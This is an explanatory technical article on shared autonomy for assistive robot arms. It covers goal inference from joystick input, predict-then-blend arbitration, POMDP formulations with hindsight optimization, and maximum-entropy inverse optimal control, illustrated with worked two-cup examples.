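# Shared autonomy as planning under uncertainty over the user's goal

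## Helping someone control a robot without knowing what they want

In shared autonomy, a person and an autonomous system control a robot together to achieve the person's goal. The user gives commands through a device such as a joystick, and the system corrects those commands or adds its own motion so that the robot reaches the goal sooner or the user has less to do. One of the earliest examples, according to *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), is a design Goertz described in 1963 for manipulators that handled radioactive material and could turn a crank even when the user gave imprecise commands. A common use today is the assistive robot arm, often mounted on a wheelchair, for people who have limited use of their own arms.

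Suppose a user eats with a robot arm that holds a fork, and there are three bites of food on the plate. The user steers the arm with a two-axis joystick (forward/back and left/right). The system has the location of each bite, but it has to infer which one the user wants, if it can, from how they move the joystick.

The bite the user wants is the goal, written g. There are usually several acceptable ways to reach a goal. The fork can come straight down on a piece of melon or enter it at a slant, and a gripper can take a cup by the side or by the rim. Each of these ways is a target. The user in this example will accept any of the goal's targets, so the system can be useful without guessing the exact angle of the fork.

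### Six dimensions and two axes

Placing a fork in space means setting six quantities, three for its position and three for its orientation (roll, pitch and yaw), but the joystick controls only two at a time. The usual solution is modal control, in which the user switches between modes that each connect the joystick to a few of the robot's dimensions. Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa, in *Shared Control in Modal Teleoperation*, give a typical division, with one mode for the two horizontal directions, another for height and roll, and a third for pitch and yaw. An arm with a gripper needs a fourth mode to open and close it. According to *LAMS* (2025), a paper on switching modes automatically, users of current systems most commonly cycle through such modes with a single button.

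To reach a bite, the user might move the fork over the plate in the horizontal mode, press the button, lower the fork, press again and tilt it. If the fork is then a centimetre too far left, the user has to cycle back to the horizontal mode to correct it, then forward again to spear the food.

Mode switching takes time and attention. Herlant and her co-authors interviewed people who live with the JACO, a commercial assistive arm made by Kinova, and all of them reported difficulty with mode switching. They had to switch often to make small adjustments and keep track of which mode the arm was in, and some found the button difficult or impossible to press. *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) reports that mode switching took about 17.4% of execution time even for able-bodied users of the JACO. The share is presumably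 higher for someone who struggles with the button. On the QuadStick, a joystick with breath-operated channels, changing the axis mapping once takes a few seconds, according to *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), a paper on a four-legged assistance robot.

*Point and Go* (2025) describes another problem with ordinary mode switching: the same push on the joystick can turn the hand in different ways depending on how the hand is already oriented, so users have to rework the mapping in their heads as the arm moves. Speed also matters a great deal to users. Herlant and her co-authors concluded from the JACO interviews that people will not use a feature that technically lets them eat from a plate but takes an hour for each bite.

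### Why the system does not simply ask

One solution is to have the user name the bite, on a touchscreen for instance, and let the robot do the rest. Sometimes this is the better design. Dragan and Srinivasa describe an experiment by You and Hauser in which users facing a hard motion-planning problem in simulation preferred to click on the goal and leave the motion to the computer. They also describe one by Kim and colleagues in which users preferred manual control to the autonomous mode for tasks such as grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute these different preferences to the difficulty of the tasks, explaining that autonomy saved a lot of time in the simulated problem but little in the grasping.

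The case for inferring the goal from motion is practical. The user is already moving the joystick, so inference requires no extra step, and they can change their mind halfway by steering somewhere else. With a menu, they would have to make another selection. A second interface may also be a burden for a user who finds one button press difficult. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) add in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that a system that keeps questioning its user would probably be frustrating. A menu could still complement inference, but a system without one, or with one that the user ignores, has to help while it is still unsure of the goal.

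### Costs, hidden states and beliefs

The vocabulary for this problem comes from planning theory, and it is easiest to learn with the goal known. Suppose the system knew that the user wanted the middle bite. It would then face a Markov decision process (MDP), a model for choosing actions in sequence in which the next state depends only on the present state and the present action. The state x is the position and orientation of the fork. An action a changes it, and in the simplest case the result is certain:

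x′ = T(x, a)

Each action has a cost, such as the time it takes, and the planner wants the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

C(x₀, a₀) + C(x₁, a₁) + C(x₂, a₂) + …

The cost-to-go of a state is the total still to be paid from there until the fork reaches the goal, if every later choice is the best one. It obeys a simple rule, which says that the best total from here is the cost of one good step plus the cost-to-go of wherever that step leads:

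V(x) = minₐ [ C(x, a) + V(x′) ]

If every second costs one unit and the quickest route to the middle bite takes six seconds, the cost-to-go is 6. Once the planner has V for every state, it can evaluate an action from its immediate cost and the cost-to-go of the next state, without tracing whole routes.

Now take the knowledge of the goal away. The left bite, the middle bite and the right bite each have their own cost-to-go from the fork's present position, and the system cannot tell which of the three numbers is the one that counts. The full state of the problem has a part that the system can observe, the fork, and a part that it cannot, the goal:

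s = (x, g)

A model for choosing actions in sequence when part of the state is hidden is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The system replaces the missing fact with a belief, which is a probability for each candidate goal given the user inputs so far:

b(g) = p(g | u₀, u₁, …, uₜ)

Before the user touches the joystick, the belief might assign a probability of one third to each bite. A push to the left raises the probability of the left bite and lowers the others. An action's cost depends on the goal g, which the system doesn't know, but the system can compute the action's average cost under the belief. A solution to a POMDP is therefore a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

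### Predict-then-blend

Most earlier work avoided planning with a whole belief. Where the system did not know the goal from the start, the usual method was to settle on one goal and help with that one. Javdani and his co-authors call this predict-then-blend. In the form that Dragan and Srinivasa gave it, the system repeats four steps at every moment:

1. It predicts the most likely goal. The crudest predictor picks the goal nearest to where the user is pointing the robot; better ones use the whole history of inputs.
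2. It computes an assistance action a, the motion that would carry the robot toward that goal.
3. It computes a confidence c in the prediction.
4. It feeds the confidence into an arbitration function, which returns a weight α between 0 and 1, and the robot carries out the mixture (1 − α)u + αa. Here u stands for the motion that the user's input would produce on its own.

At α = 0 the user has direct control, and at α = 1 the robot ignores the joystick. For the confidence, Dragan and Srinivasa offer a measure based on distance alone:

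c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

In this formula, d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the threshold beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 20 centimetres, confidence is 0 when the fork is 30 centimetres from the predicted bite, 0.25 at 15 centimetres and 0.75 at 5 centimetres. If the designer sets α equal to c, assistance makes up a quarter of the motion at 15 centimetres and three quarters at 5. The designer can instead use the probability of the predicted goal as the confidence, and can also choose a different curve to map c to α. Dragan and Srinivasa call the curve timid if α stays small even at high confidence, and aggressive if α becomes large even at low confidence.

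They compared the two modes in an experiment with eight students, who moved a robot arm by moving their own bodies and tried to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the tasks, the experimenters told the robot the right object. In the other half, the robot assumed the nearer object and headed for it until the user's motion came closer to the right one. Tasks with a wrong prediction took about 30 seconds longer. The timid mode was clearly faster when the prediction was wrong, but on hard tasks with a right prediction the aggressive mode was faster for every user. From these times, Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive assistance saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure comes from eight people and staged errors, so it can't be assumed to hold for other robots. The asymmetry between wrong and right predictions is more general,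 because a user who fights a wrong one has to undo the robot's motion before making their own.

People build systems this way because each step is a separate module, and a designer can use an existing motion planner unchanged, since it only has to handle one goal at a time. The computation is also fast. While the system is unsure, α is near zero and the user has nearly full control, so a bad guess made far from the food does little harm. Dragan and Srinivasa also prove that, under blending, some user input can always move the robot, except in contrived cases such as assistance that always opposes the user's input with exactly the weight needed to cancel it.

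That protection weakens when confidence is high, and modal control weakens it further. If the prediction is wrong and α is large, the user may not be able to overpower the assistance. Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa note that this is more likely when the system can act in all the robot's dimensions, because the user can only push back in the two or three that the current mode covers. For example, a fork that is tilting toward the wrong bite will keep tilting while the user is in the horizontal mode. Restricting the assistance to the user's current mode prevents it from acting in dimensions the user can't control, but then the system can't save the user any mode switches while it moves.

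The larger problem with predict-then-blend is that it helps so little early on. When the fork is 30 centimetres above and behind the plate and the three bites are close together, the distance formula gives zero confidence, so the user steers the whole approach alone and makes all the mode switches it requires. Yet the fork has to move forward, come down and point its tines at the plate whichever bite the user wants. Using the probability of the predicted goal as the confidence doesn't help much, because a user who is heading for the plate gives much the same inputs for all three bites and the belief stays near one third each. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration*, observe that a confident prediction may be impossible until the user has nearly reached the goal. By then the user has already done most of the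 work that assistance could have saved.

The alternative is to plan for the whole belief, choosing at each moment the action with the lowest expected cost over all the candidate goals. Some actions help with several goals, so the system can start helping before it knows which goal the user has.

### Where the approach came from

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), a journal paper that followed the pair's conference work, gave the standard account of blending. Dragan and Srinivasa had already shown that many older techniques fit the same formula, including force fields that push the robot away from obstacles and "virtual fixtures" that hold it to a path. They concluded from their user study that arbitration should depend on context, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

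*Recognition, prediction, and planning for assisted teleoperation of freeform tasks* (Hauser, 2013) presented a system that bases its assistance on a probability distribution over the user's possible goals. As Javdani and his co-authors describe it, the planner finds the trajectory with the lowest expected cost under the current distribution, follows it for a while, updates the distribution from the user's inputs and plans again. It simplifies the problem to plan quickly, assuming that no further information about the goal will arrive and using the squared distance to the goal as the cost.

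Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell then wrote the problem as a POMDP in which the user's goal is the hidden state. POMDP models of assistance already existed. Fern and Tadepalli had studied one for a software assistant that suggests actions for a user to accept or reject, and others had used them to build computer-game partners. The 2015 paper applied the model to a robot that moves continuously while the user steers it. The formulation allows any cost for which a planner can compute a cost-to-go, and it can be extended to predict what the user will do next. Solving the POMDP exactly is impractical, so the paper uses an approximation called hindsight optimization. In its user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than under predict-then-blend, but many of them still leaned toward the older method, which they felt gave them more control.

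## Writing the assistance problem down

To write shared autonomy as a POMDP, a designer must specify what the state contains, who acts first, what moves the robot, how the user behaves and what the cost function is. The most general version is in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the 2018 journal paper. It differs from the 2015 formulation in what moves the robot and in what the cost function penalizes, although both versions produce the same motion in practice.

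### Two cups on a table

In a made-up example, a gripper starts at (0, 0) on a table. Cup A is ahead and to the left, at (4, 3), and cup B is ahead and to the right, at (4, −3). The user wants one of them, and the system initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The gripper moves one unit of distance per step. Each step has a cost of 1 (0.5 for half a step) until the gripper reaches the cup the user wants.

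With these numbers, the cost-to-go is the straight-line distance. From the start, it is √(4² + 3²) = 5 for both cups. If the gripper moves one unit straight ahead, to (1, 0), the cost-to-go falls to about 4.24 for both cups. If it moves one unit directly toward cup A, to (0.8, 0.6), the cost-to-go falls to 4 for A but only to about 4.82 for B.

### The elements of the model

The state is again s = (x, g), where x is the robot's position and g is the user's goal. At the start of the two-cup example, the state is either ((0, 0), A) or ((0, 0), B).

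At each time step, the user gives an input u, and the system observes it before choosing an assistance action a. The system can therefore use the latest input both as evidence about the goal and as a command to take into account before the robot moves.

A transition function gives the probability of each next state:

T(x′ | x, u, a)

This form allows random transitions, but in their teleoperation experiments Javdani and colleagues used a deterministic version in which the robot applies the user's velocity and the system's velocity together. The goal stays the same, so (x, g) always leads to (x′, g). In the 2015 version, only the system's action a moved the robot. A known function D translated the joystick input u into D(u), the motion it would cause under direct control, and the system could take D(u) into account when choosing a. The two-cup example follows the 2015 convention, so a is the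 gripper's whole motion, and the gripper moves at a constant speed of one unit per step.

The model also needs a user policy for each goal:

p(u | x, g)

The user policy for goal g gives the probability of each input when the robot is at x and the user wants g. A user who wants cup A will probably push ahead and to the left, and one who wants cup B will probably push ahead and to the right. User inputs are the POMDP's observations, and the user policies determine how informative each one is about the goal. After every input, the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the goals under which that input was likely.

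The last element is the robot cost, C_g(x, u, a), which depends on the goal. In a standard POMDP, the cost depends on the state and the action but not on the observation, which here is the user's input u. Javdani and colleagues let the cost depend on u as well because earlier work suggested that users prefer to keep control. A designer can then assign a higher cost to robot actions that depart from what the user asked for.

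### The value of a belief

A policy π for the system is a rule that gives an action for every belief and user input. Its value is the total cost that the system can expect to pay when it starts from belief b and follows the rule:

V^π(b) = E[ C_g(x₀, u₀, a₀) + C_g(x₁, u₁, a₁) + … ]

One way to understand the expectation E is to imagine simulating the task many times. Each simulation draws a goal from the belief and then draws the user's inputs from the policy for that goal. The system sees only the inputs, updates its belief after each one and acts according to π. The average total cost over all the simulations is V^π(b), and the value of the belief is the lowest average that any policy can achieve:

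V*(b) = min_π V^π(b)

In the two-cup example, this value would be 5 if the system knew the goal. Suppose instead that the user never touches the joystick and the system learns whether a cup is the right one only when it gets there. The best plan is to go to one cup and, if it is the wrong one, cross the 6 units to the other. The system then travels 5 units half the time and 11 the other half, or 8 on average. If the user does steer, the value of the even belief lies between 5 and 8, and it is closer to 5 the sooner the inputs reveal the goal.

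To choose a single action, the system compares the expected cost of each one now with what it leaves to pay later:

Q*(b, u, a) = Σ_g b(g) C_g(x, u, a) + E[ V*(b′) ]

a* = argminₐ Q*(b, u, a)

Here b already accounts for the current input, and b′ combines the belief at the next step with the robot's new position. The optimal action a* is the one with the lowest Q*.

The first term is a weighted average, which is easy to compute. The second is hard because V*(b′) depends on every input the user might give next, the belief that would follow from each input, the best action for each of those beliefs, and so on to the end of the task. Problems of this type, which Fern and Tadepalli called hidden-goal MDPs, are hard to solve exactly even though only the goal is hidden. In his doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (2017), Javdani notes that recent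 approximate solvers for continuous actions took several seconds to select one action. His own system can update its assistance 50 times a second because hindsight optimization replaces the second term with a much simpler one.

### What a step should cost

For the user's cost, Javdani and colleagues chose a function of the distance d between the hand and a target after the step. It has two settings, a maximum cost k and a radius δ:

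C = k, if d > δ

C = k · d/δ, if d ≤ δ

The cost is constant far from the target and linear near it. If k is 1 and δ is 10 centimetres, a step that ends 40 or 15 centimetres away has a cost of 1, and a step that ends 5 centimetres away has a cost of 0.5.

The shape reflects how people steered. Javdani and his co-authors had observed that users make fast, constant progress while they are far from the goal and slow down near it to align the hand. The other reason was speed of computation, since this cost has a cost-to-go that the system can calculate from a formula instead of by search. For a hand that moves straight to the target at speed v, adding up the costs along the way gives:

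V = k(d − δ/2)/v, if d > δ

V = k d²/(2δv), if d ≤ δ

The system moves the robot in the direction that reduces the cost-to-go, so the slope of V determines how strongly it pulls toward a target. The slope is constant outside the radius, but inside it shrinks in proportion to d and reaches zero at the target. Assistance therefore fades over the last few centimetres, which lets the user adjust the final pose. The two-cup example uses only the constant-slope part, with k and v equal to 1 and a negligible radius, so V = d.

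According to *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), systems of this kind commonly use some measure of the Euclidean distance between the goal and the hand as a cost. Their behavior depends on whether that distance is the cost of one step or the total remaining cost, called the cost-to-go. If every step costs the remaining distance, the cost-to-go grows with the square of the distance, so its slope is steeper for goals that are farther away. A system that averages over two equally likely goals would then pull harder toward the far one. If every step costs the same amount, the cost-to-go is proportional to the distance, and the system pulls equally toward both.

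The formula gives the cost for one target, and a goal usually has several. In one illustration by Javdani and his co-authors, a ball has 16 possible grasp poses. They prove that, if the robot's motion and the user's policy are both deterministic, the cost-to-go of the goal is the cost-to-go of its cheapest target:

V_g(x) = min_κ V_κ(x)

where κ stands for a target. The planner can thus handle each grasp pose separately and take the lowest result.

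Javdani and colleagues describe their cost function as a baseline and "by no means the best". It doesn't account for obstacles and measures time rather than effort. After their feeding study, they suggested giving rotation and mode switches separate costs, because they believed users found these much more tedious than moving the hand from place to place.

### Whether to penalize departures from the user's input

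The robot also needs a cost function, and the simplest choice is to give it the user's. The 2017 version does this by evaluating the user's cost function on the assistance action a. The designer then specifies only one function, or learns it from demonstrations, and the system uses it both to interpret the user's inputs and to choose its own actions. Sharing the function also makes the robot move roughly as users do, quickly at first and more slowly near the object.

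In 2015, Javdani and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the user's command:

robot cost = user's cost + |a − D(u)|²

They needed a term of this kind because only the action a moved the robot. Without it, the joystick would have served only as evidence about the goal. A system that was sure the goal was a cup could then have driven straight at the cup, even if the user wanted to go around a glass on the way.

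The two versions look different but lead to the same motion after linearization, which means treating the cost-to-go as a straight slope over the short distance of one step. Write h for that slope and, to keep the notation short, u for the motion D(u). In the 2015 version the system minimizes

h · a + |a − u|²

and the minimum is at a = u − h/2. The robot carries out the user's motion plus a correction in the direction of falling cost. In the 2017 version the robot carries out u in any case and the system adds the correction as its own action, so the penalty is no longer necessary. If the user pushes one centimetre forward and the correction is 0.3 centimetres to the left, the hand moves one centimetre forward and 0.3 to the left in both versions.

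*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) uses a different penalty. In its setting, some goals are better than others whatever the user wants. For example, the user may be steering toward a bottle that is too heavy for the robot. The joystick does not move the arm directly, so a system that optimized only task performance would always go to the better bottle and ignore the user. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every step in which the robot appears to the user to be heading for a different goal from the user's. If the user is unlikely to give way, the expected penalty for disagreeing grows until following the user is the better choice. Javdani and his co-authors don't need this penalty because they assume that the user's choice of goal is right and define the robot's cost function by that goal.

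### Four assumptions to check

The model depends on four assumptions, each of which removes a hard part of the problem. A system can fail when any of them is false, so a builder should check them against the intended task.

1. The user's goal does not change. The user may still change how they reach it, for example by switching from one grasp pose to another. With a fixed goal, every input since the start is evidence about the same question, and the designer doesn't have to model how people change their minds. Nikolaidis and colleagues drop this assumption and let the user switch to the robot's goal with some probability, which they call adaptability. The system then has to estimate the adaptability as well as the goal, and keep a record of recent moves from which the user might guess where the robot is going. Javdani and colleagues consider that model more general but computationally intractable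 when states and actions are continuous.

2. The goal is on the list. The system then has to keep only one probability and one cost-to-go for each entry. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, describe the usual approach as a special case of a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a set of weighted guesses about something hidden. A full particle filter keeps proposing new guesses, whereas most shared autonomy systems draw up the list once and afterwards change only the weights. Fu and her co-authors revise the list during the task, so that "put food in the oven" can become a candidate once the user has opened the oven. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) also treats the true goal as the hidden state of a POMDP but relaxes the requirements of a predefined list and a known transition function.

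3. The user ignores the assistance. Their inputs depend only on x and g, as if the system's action were always zero. This lets the designer use existing models of how a person steers alone. The ideal, according to Javdani, would be a cooperative game in which the user and the robot learn each other's strategies, and the user might even teach the robot how to help. He found this too expensive to compute for continuous motion, and the version in his thesis that models the user's response to assistance works only in discrete worlds. The simplification has a price even if it predicts the goal well. A system that expected the user to rely on it could choose a route that is hard to steer by hand but easy for the robot, and this model gives it no reason to.

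4. The system can observe x. The belief then has to cover only the goals, an arrangement that planners call a mixed-observability MDP. Suppose the table in the two-cup example were a grid of 100 by 100 cells. If the gripper's position were also hidden, the belief would need a probability for each of 20,000 combinations of cell and cup, but with the position known it needs only two. *FHHOP* (2012), a paper on planning in large POMDPs, describes the same reduction in general terms, and *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (2020) adds that belief updates become much cheaper when the hidden part is small compared with the whole state. The positions of the cups have to be known too, because the system can't compute a distance to a cup it hasn't located.

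## Inferring the goal from the user's inputs

When the user pushes the joystick to the left, the system must estimate how likely that push would be if they wanted cup A and how likely it would be if they wanted cup B. The user policy p(u | x, g) gives both probabilities, and Bayes' rule turns them into a belief about the goal. Javdani and colleagues allow any user policy that yields probabilities, but they chose maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, which models a noisily optimal user whose behavior becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. It uses an explicit cost function, which the system can also use to choose its own actions.

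### From costs to probabilities

The model first assigns a probability to a whole sequence of robot positions and user inputs, written ξ. If C_g(ξ) is the total cost of the sequence for a user who wants goal g, then

p(ξ | g) = exp(−C_g(ξ)) / Z_g

A sequence with a cost one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times less likely, and one with a cost ten units higher is about 22,000 times less likely. Two routes with the same cost are equally likely, and even a clumsy detour has a nonzero probability.

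The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions would match the average features of a set of demonstrations, such as path length. The principle selects the most spread-out of these, so that the model assumes nothing else about how people move. The method is called inverse optimal control because it estimates a cost function from behavior, whereas ordinary optimal control computes behavior from a cost function. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) used the model to predict where people would walk. They learned costs for features of the surroundings instead of storing paths, so the predictor could also work in rearranged or unfamiliar places.

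The divisor Z_g, known as the partition function, is the sum of exp(−C_g(ξ)) over every possible sequence. It makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is the part of the formula that takes the most computation. With three possible inputs at each of 20 time steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. With a joystick that moves continuously, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many sequences.

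### Adding up the sequences one step at a time

The system can compute the partition function without listing the sequences, because the cost of a sequence is the sum of its step costs. All the sequences that begin with input u share the factor exp(−C_g(x, u)), and what remains is the same problem from the next position, x′. Let Vˢ_g(x), the soft cost-to-go, be minus the logarithm of the partition function for sequences that start at x. Then

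Qˢ_g(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + Vˢ_g(x′)

Vˢ_g(x) = softminᵤ Qˢ_g(x, u)

where softminᵤ f(u) = −log Σᵤ exp(−f(u)). The calculation, called soft-minimum value iteration, starts at the last time step and works backward. It has the same form as the rule for the ordinary cost-to-go, with a soft minimum in place of the minimum.

A soft minimum is always lower than the lowest number in the list, and the gap grows as the other numbers get closer to the lowest. The soft minimum of 5 and 10 is 4.99, but that of 5 and 5 is 4.31. A position therefore has a low soft cost-to-go if it offers many low-cost ways to continue, even when none of them has a lower cost than the best route from another position.

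The probability of an input is the share of the total weight that belongs to sequences beginning with that input. That share is exp(−Qˢ) divided by exp(−Vˢ), or

p(u | x, g) = exp(Vˢ_g(x) − Qˢ_g(x, u))

### One push in the two-cup example

In the made-up two-cup example, suppose the user can only push the joystick ahead, left or right from the start, and each input would move the gripper one unit under direct control. To keep the arithmetic short, the model treats the user as noisy for this step and perfect afterwards. The cost of each input is therefore the step cost of 1 plus the ordinary cost-to-go, which is the straight-line distance.

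| Input | Position it leads to | Q for cup A | Q for cup B | Probability if A | Probability if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | (1, 0) | 5.24 | 5.24 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Left | (0, 1) | 5.47 | 6.66 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Right | (0, −1) | 6.66 | 5.47 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

For cup A, the soft minimum of the three Q values is 4.53, so the probability of a push to the left is exp(4.53 − 5.47) ≈ 0.39.

Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each goal by the probability of the input under that goal and rescales the results to add up to one:

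b_new(g) = p(u | x, g) b(g) / Σ_g′ p(u | x, g′) b(g′)

If both cups start out equally probable, a push to the left raises the probability of cup A to about 0.77, while a push ahead leaves it at 0.5. Ahead is the most likely input for either cup, and it is equally likely for both, so it doesn't help distinguish them. For the same reason, the belief over three bites on a plate stays nearly even while the user is still approaching the plate.

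After several inputs, the system multiplies their probabilities, computing each one at the position where the user gave that input. The initial belief can give every cup the same probability, or it can favor a cup the user often picks.

### Continuous inputs

A robot arm moves in six dimensions and a joystick moves continuously, so the soft minimum becomes an integral that is difficult to compute many times a second. For their experiments, Javdani and colleagues borrowed an approximation from Dragan and Srinivasa. It treats the cost of a sequence as a bowl around the best sequence, ξ*:

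C_g(ξ) ≈ V_g(x) + ½ (ξ − ξ*)ᵀ H (ξ − ξ*)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the cost rises as the user departs from the best sequence. The integral of exp(−C_g(ξ)) is then exp(−V_g(x)) times a number that depends only on H. If H is the same for every position and goal, that number cancels in Bayes' rule, and the ordinary cost-to-go can replace the soft one:

weight of u under g = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

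The exponent is the negative of the input's extra cost relative to the best input. In the two-cup example, a push to the left has an extra cost of 0.47 units if the user wants cup A and 1.66 if they want cup B. The ratio of the two weights is about 3.3 to 1, which again gives a belief of 0.77 in A. The one-step model and the approximation agree exactly here because the cups are symmetric about the gripper. With cups at different distances, they would give slightly different beliefs.

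The assumption about H is least plausible when the goals differ in how much room they leave for deviation. For example, one cup might stand in the open and another behind a narrow gap, where a small deviation is penalized far more heavily. An obstacle in the middle of the table causes a different problem, because a single bowl can describe routes to the left of the obstacle or routes to the right, but not both.

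In some tasks, inputs change the position linearly and the cost of each step is quadratic, so the cost of a whole sequence is exactly quadratic. Monfort, Liu and Ziebart (2015), in *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, used this case to predict the paths and targets of hand motions, and reported that the method stays efficient when the state has many dimensions. Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012), in *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, had already applied inverse optimal control to computer pointing, to predict which of many neighboring items the user is about to select. They fitted a model of pointer movement to users' past movements, because simpler methods were inaccurate when the items were close together.

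A learned model like this suits a task with plenty of recordings and few dimensions. For a robot arm, Gopinath and Argall (2020) note in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* that learning a cost function that holds across the whole space takes many samples, and that simple hand-written costs have worked well for predicting goals. The usual learning method makes the demonstrated paths as likely as possible, but the resulting model can describe the shape of paths well and still be poor at telling neighboring goals apart. In *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, Gaurav and Ziebart (2019) instead trained the model to make the correct goal as likely as possible, and found that this improved goal prediction in a pointing task and on a dataset of everyday activities.

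### Several grasps on one cup

A user who wants a cup might be heading for its side or its rim. For assistance, the cost-to-go of the cup is the cost-to-go of its cheapest target. Prediction needs a different rule, because the user may not be heading for the cheapest one. Javdani and colleagues prove that the soft values of a goal are soft minimums over its targets, written κ:

Vˢ_g(x) = softmin_κ Vˢ_κ(x)

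Qˢ_g(x, u) = softmin_κ Qˢ_κ(x, u)

The proof gives each combination of a path and a target a probability proportional to exp(−C_κ(ξ)) and then adds up over the targets. Dividing the weight of the paths that begin with u by the weight of all paths gives

p(u | x, g) = Σ_κ exp(−Qˢ_κ(x, u)) / Σ_κ exp(−Vˢ_κ(x))

which is exp(Vˢ_g − Qˢ_g) once the soft minimums are written in. The designer can therefore compute soft values for each grasp pose separately and combine them at the end.

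The result can also be read as an average of the user policies for the individual targets, weighted toward those with the lowest cost from the present position. Suppose a cup has one grasp on its left and another of equal cost on its right. If the user can only push left or right, and pushing away from a grasp has a cost two units higher than pushing toward it, the policy for the left grasp alone assigns a probability of 0.88 to a left push. For the cup as a whole, each push has a probability of 0.5. A push in either direction therefore counts less against the cup than a push away from the grasp would if the system had listed only one. The weights depend on where the hand is now, so the user can start toward the side of the cup and finish at the rim without the model treating it as a change of goal.

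### When the robot's own motion counts as evidence

There is a shortcut that makes prediction cheaper still. Suppose that each position is the result of the user's previous input, as it is under direct control. When the system multiplies the weights exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)) over the whole path, the cost-to-go of every intermediate position appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything in between cancels, leaving

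exp(V_g(x₀) − C_g(ξ) − V_g(x))

where x₀ is the start, x is the present position and C_g(ξ) is the cost of the path so far. A goal scores well if the path so far, plus the best route onward, is hardly more expensive than the best route from the start would have been. The predictor no longer needs the individual inputs.

In shared autonomy, the positions depend partly on the system's own actions, so the terms no longer cancel. A predictor that uses the shortcut anyway attributes the system's motion to the user. Javdani and colleagues warn that this creates positive feedback. The system moves toward a goal it has estimated as likely, counts that motion as evidence for the goal, raises the goal's probability and assists more strongly.

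This can happen quickly in the two-cup example. Suppose the user pushes left once, which puts the belief in cup A at 0.77, and then lets go of the joystick while the system drives the gripper straight toward A. Under the shortcut, the belief rises to 0.88 after one unit of travel, 0.95 after two and 0.98 after three, even though the user has given no further input.

Javdani and colleagues avoid the loop by scoring only what the user did:

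p(ξ | g) = p(u₀ | x₀, g) × p(u₁ | x₁, g) × … × p(uₜ | xₜ, g)

Each factor is the probability of the user's input at a position the robot actually visited, however it got there. If the user lets go, the hand may therefore keep moving while the belief about the goal stays the same. This also follows from the cost function, since standing still far from every target adds the same cost under every goal.

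The difference matters most when the system is wrong about the goal. Suppose that, after those three units of travel, the user pushes right because they wanted cup B. With the one-step model, this push lowers a belief of 0.77 in A to 0.42, so B becomes the more likely cup. The same push lowers the inflated belief of 0.98 only to 0.93, so the user has to keep correcting the system.

### How much to read into one push

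A push to the left means more from a user with steady hands than from one with a tremor. A common way to express this is a rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the cost:

p(u | x, g) ∝ exp(−β Q_g(x, u))

At β = 0, every input is equally likely, so the belief never changes. As β grows, the modeled user comes to choose the best input nearly every time. In the two-cup example, one push to the left raises the belief in cup A from 0.5 to 0.56 if β is 0.2, to 0.77 if β is 1, and to 0.97 if β is 3. An accidental push can change the belief sharply if β is too high for the user. If β is too low, the system needs many inputs to learn what it should have learned from one or two. A system can also estimate β during use and treat a low value as a sign that its model is wrong.

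The formula from Javdani and colleagues has no separate β, but multiplying every cost by three has the same effect as setting β to 3. The maximum step cost k therefore also determines how fast the belief changes. A designer who raises k to get stronger assistance also makes the predictor more confident, unless they lower β to compensate.

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, fitted β to data from a pilot experiment and got 0.045. Their Q is the angle between the user's command and the command that a simple controller would give for the same goal. Their printed formula has a plus sign in the exponent, although a cost needs a minus. The value of β can be reused in another system only if the unit of the angle is known. A command at right angles to the ideal one would have less than 2% of the weight of a perfectly aligned one if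 the angle is in degrees, but 93% if it is in radians, in which case a single command would hardly affect the inference.

### Users who change their minds or stop pushing

Jain and Argall also let the goal change during the task. Before each update, their filter moves a little probability from every goal to the others:

bₜ(g) ∝ p(uₜ | xₜ, g) Σ_g′ p(g | g′) bₜ₋₁(g′)

The user's goal stays the same with probability 1 − Δ and otherwise switches to one of the other goals, each equally likely. Δ is set to 0.1. When Δ = 0, the filter reduces to the Bayes update for a fixed goal.

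Even a small Δ greatly reduces the weight of old evidence. Suppose the gripper is held at the start of the two-cup example while the user pushes left ten times. With a fixed goal, it then takes ten pushes to the right to bring the belief back to 0.5. With Δ = 0.1, the belief in cup A levels off at about 0.95, and two pushes to the right make B the more likely cup.

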